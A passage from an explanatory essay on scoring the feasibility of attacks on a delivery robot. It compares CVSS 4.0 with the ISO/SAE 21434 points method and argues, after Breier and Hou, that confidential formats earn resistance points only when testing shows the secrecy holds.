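$$8.22 \times 0.62 \times 0.44 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 1.62$$

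Nothing in the formula represents knowledge of the item, so the result is 1.62 whether the format is public or confidential.

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the current version of the standard maintained by FIRST, requires analysts to assume that the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability" and advanced knowledge of the target, including its general configuration and default defences. If an attack works repeatedly without getting around a security mechanism, its complexity is rated low, however much the attacker had to learn first.

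Target-specific secrets are an exception, because an attacker can't obtain them through any amount of reconnaissance and has to get them separately for each target. A different random authentication key in each delivery robot would qualify and raise the attack's complexity. The message format wouldn't, because it is the same in every robot and an attacker can learn it by watching. A key shared by the whole fleet wouldn't seem to qualify either, since an attacker could extract it from a single robot.

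Version 4.0 also separates two difficulties that version 3.1 combined. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), getting around a security mechanism can be much harder than repeating an attack until its timing works, yet both used to reduce the score by the same amount. Analysts now record security mechanisms under "attack complexity", and conditions such as timing under "attack requirements". The need to get between the robot and the cloud model also belongs under attack requirements, so CVSS takes some account of the attacker's position, but it still assumes that he knows the system.

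A company can later lower the score through a separate group of threat metrics if no instructions for an attack are public and nobody is known to have used it. These metrics concern what is generally known about the attack, whereas the points in ISO/SAE 21434 concern how closely the maker guards information about the product.

When engineers use CVSS to rate feasibility, it gives easy and hard physical attacks the same rating. The formula assigns physical access such a low value that the result can't exceed 0.91, and the standard rates anything up to 1.05 as very low. As Breier and Hou show, an open debugging port that exposes a fleet-wide key gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested security chip. An attack by a thief who takes one delivery robot apart would therefore be rated very low even if the key he found opened all the others. The points method can rate these cases differently,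 because someone who owns a robot of the same type has an unlimited window of opportunity and scores 0 for it.

### Whether secrecy should lower a rating

Giving points for secrecy seems to contradict Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. In the calculation above, a manufacturer could add 7 points by marking its message format as confidential, which would change the rating from high to medium even though the robot stayed the same. The manufacturer would then have less reason to authenticate the replies.

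Defenders of the points can reply that feasibility and severity are different questions. FIRST warns that a CVSS base score measures severity and should not be used alone to measure risk. Two flaws can have equally bad consequences even if anyone with a laptop can exploit one and the other requires a document that only five people have seen. An operator who can fix only one this month should fix the one that requires only a laptop. Assuming a fully informed attacker in both cases would hide that difference.

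The reply justifies counting the knowledge an attacker needs as part of an attack's difficulty, but not accepting the manufacturer's word for how much difficulty it adds. Breier and Hou, writing about attacks on car hardware, propose the rule "Obscurity is not rated as resistance" and score knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from another unit of the same type. For the delivery robot, the "Unknown format" test could supply such evidence. The format deserves no points if six testers with an hour of recordings all produce a valid false reply the same afternoon, and some points if none of them manages it in a month, even with a second robot to take apart.

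Those points would also need an expiry date, because later attackers can reuse the first one's work. Breier and Hou illustrate this with an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a car computer while it checks its software. The first attacker may need up to six months, which brings the total to 27 points and a feasibility rating of very low. Someone who follows the published method needs a week and the same equipment, so the total drops to 11 and the feasibility rating rises to high. Smart card evaluators account for this by rating how hard an attack is to discover separately from how hard it is to repeat on another card, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make that distinction.

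For the delivery robot, discovery with an insider's help scores 15, and repetition scores 8 once somebody has posted the message format online. Breier and Hou would have the manufacturer watch for such posts for as long as it supports the product, and reassess the rating when one appears.
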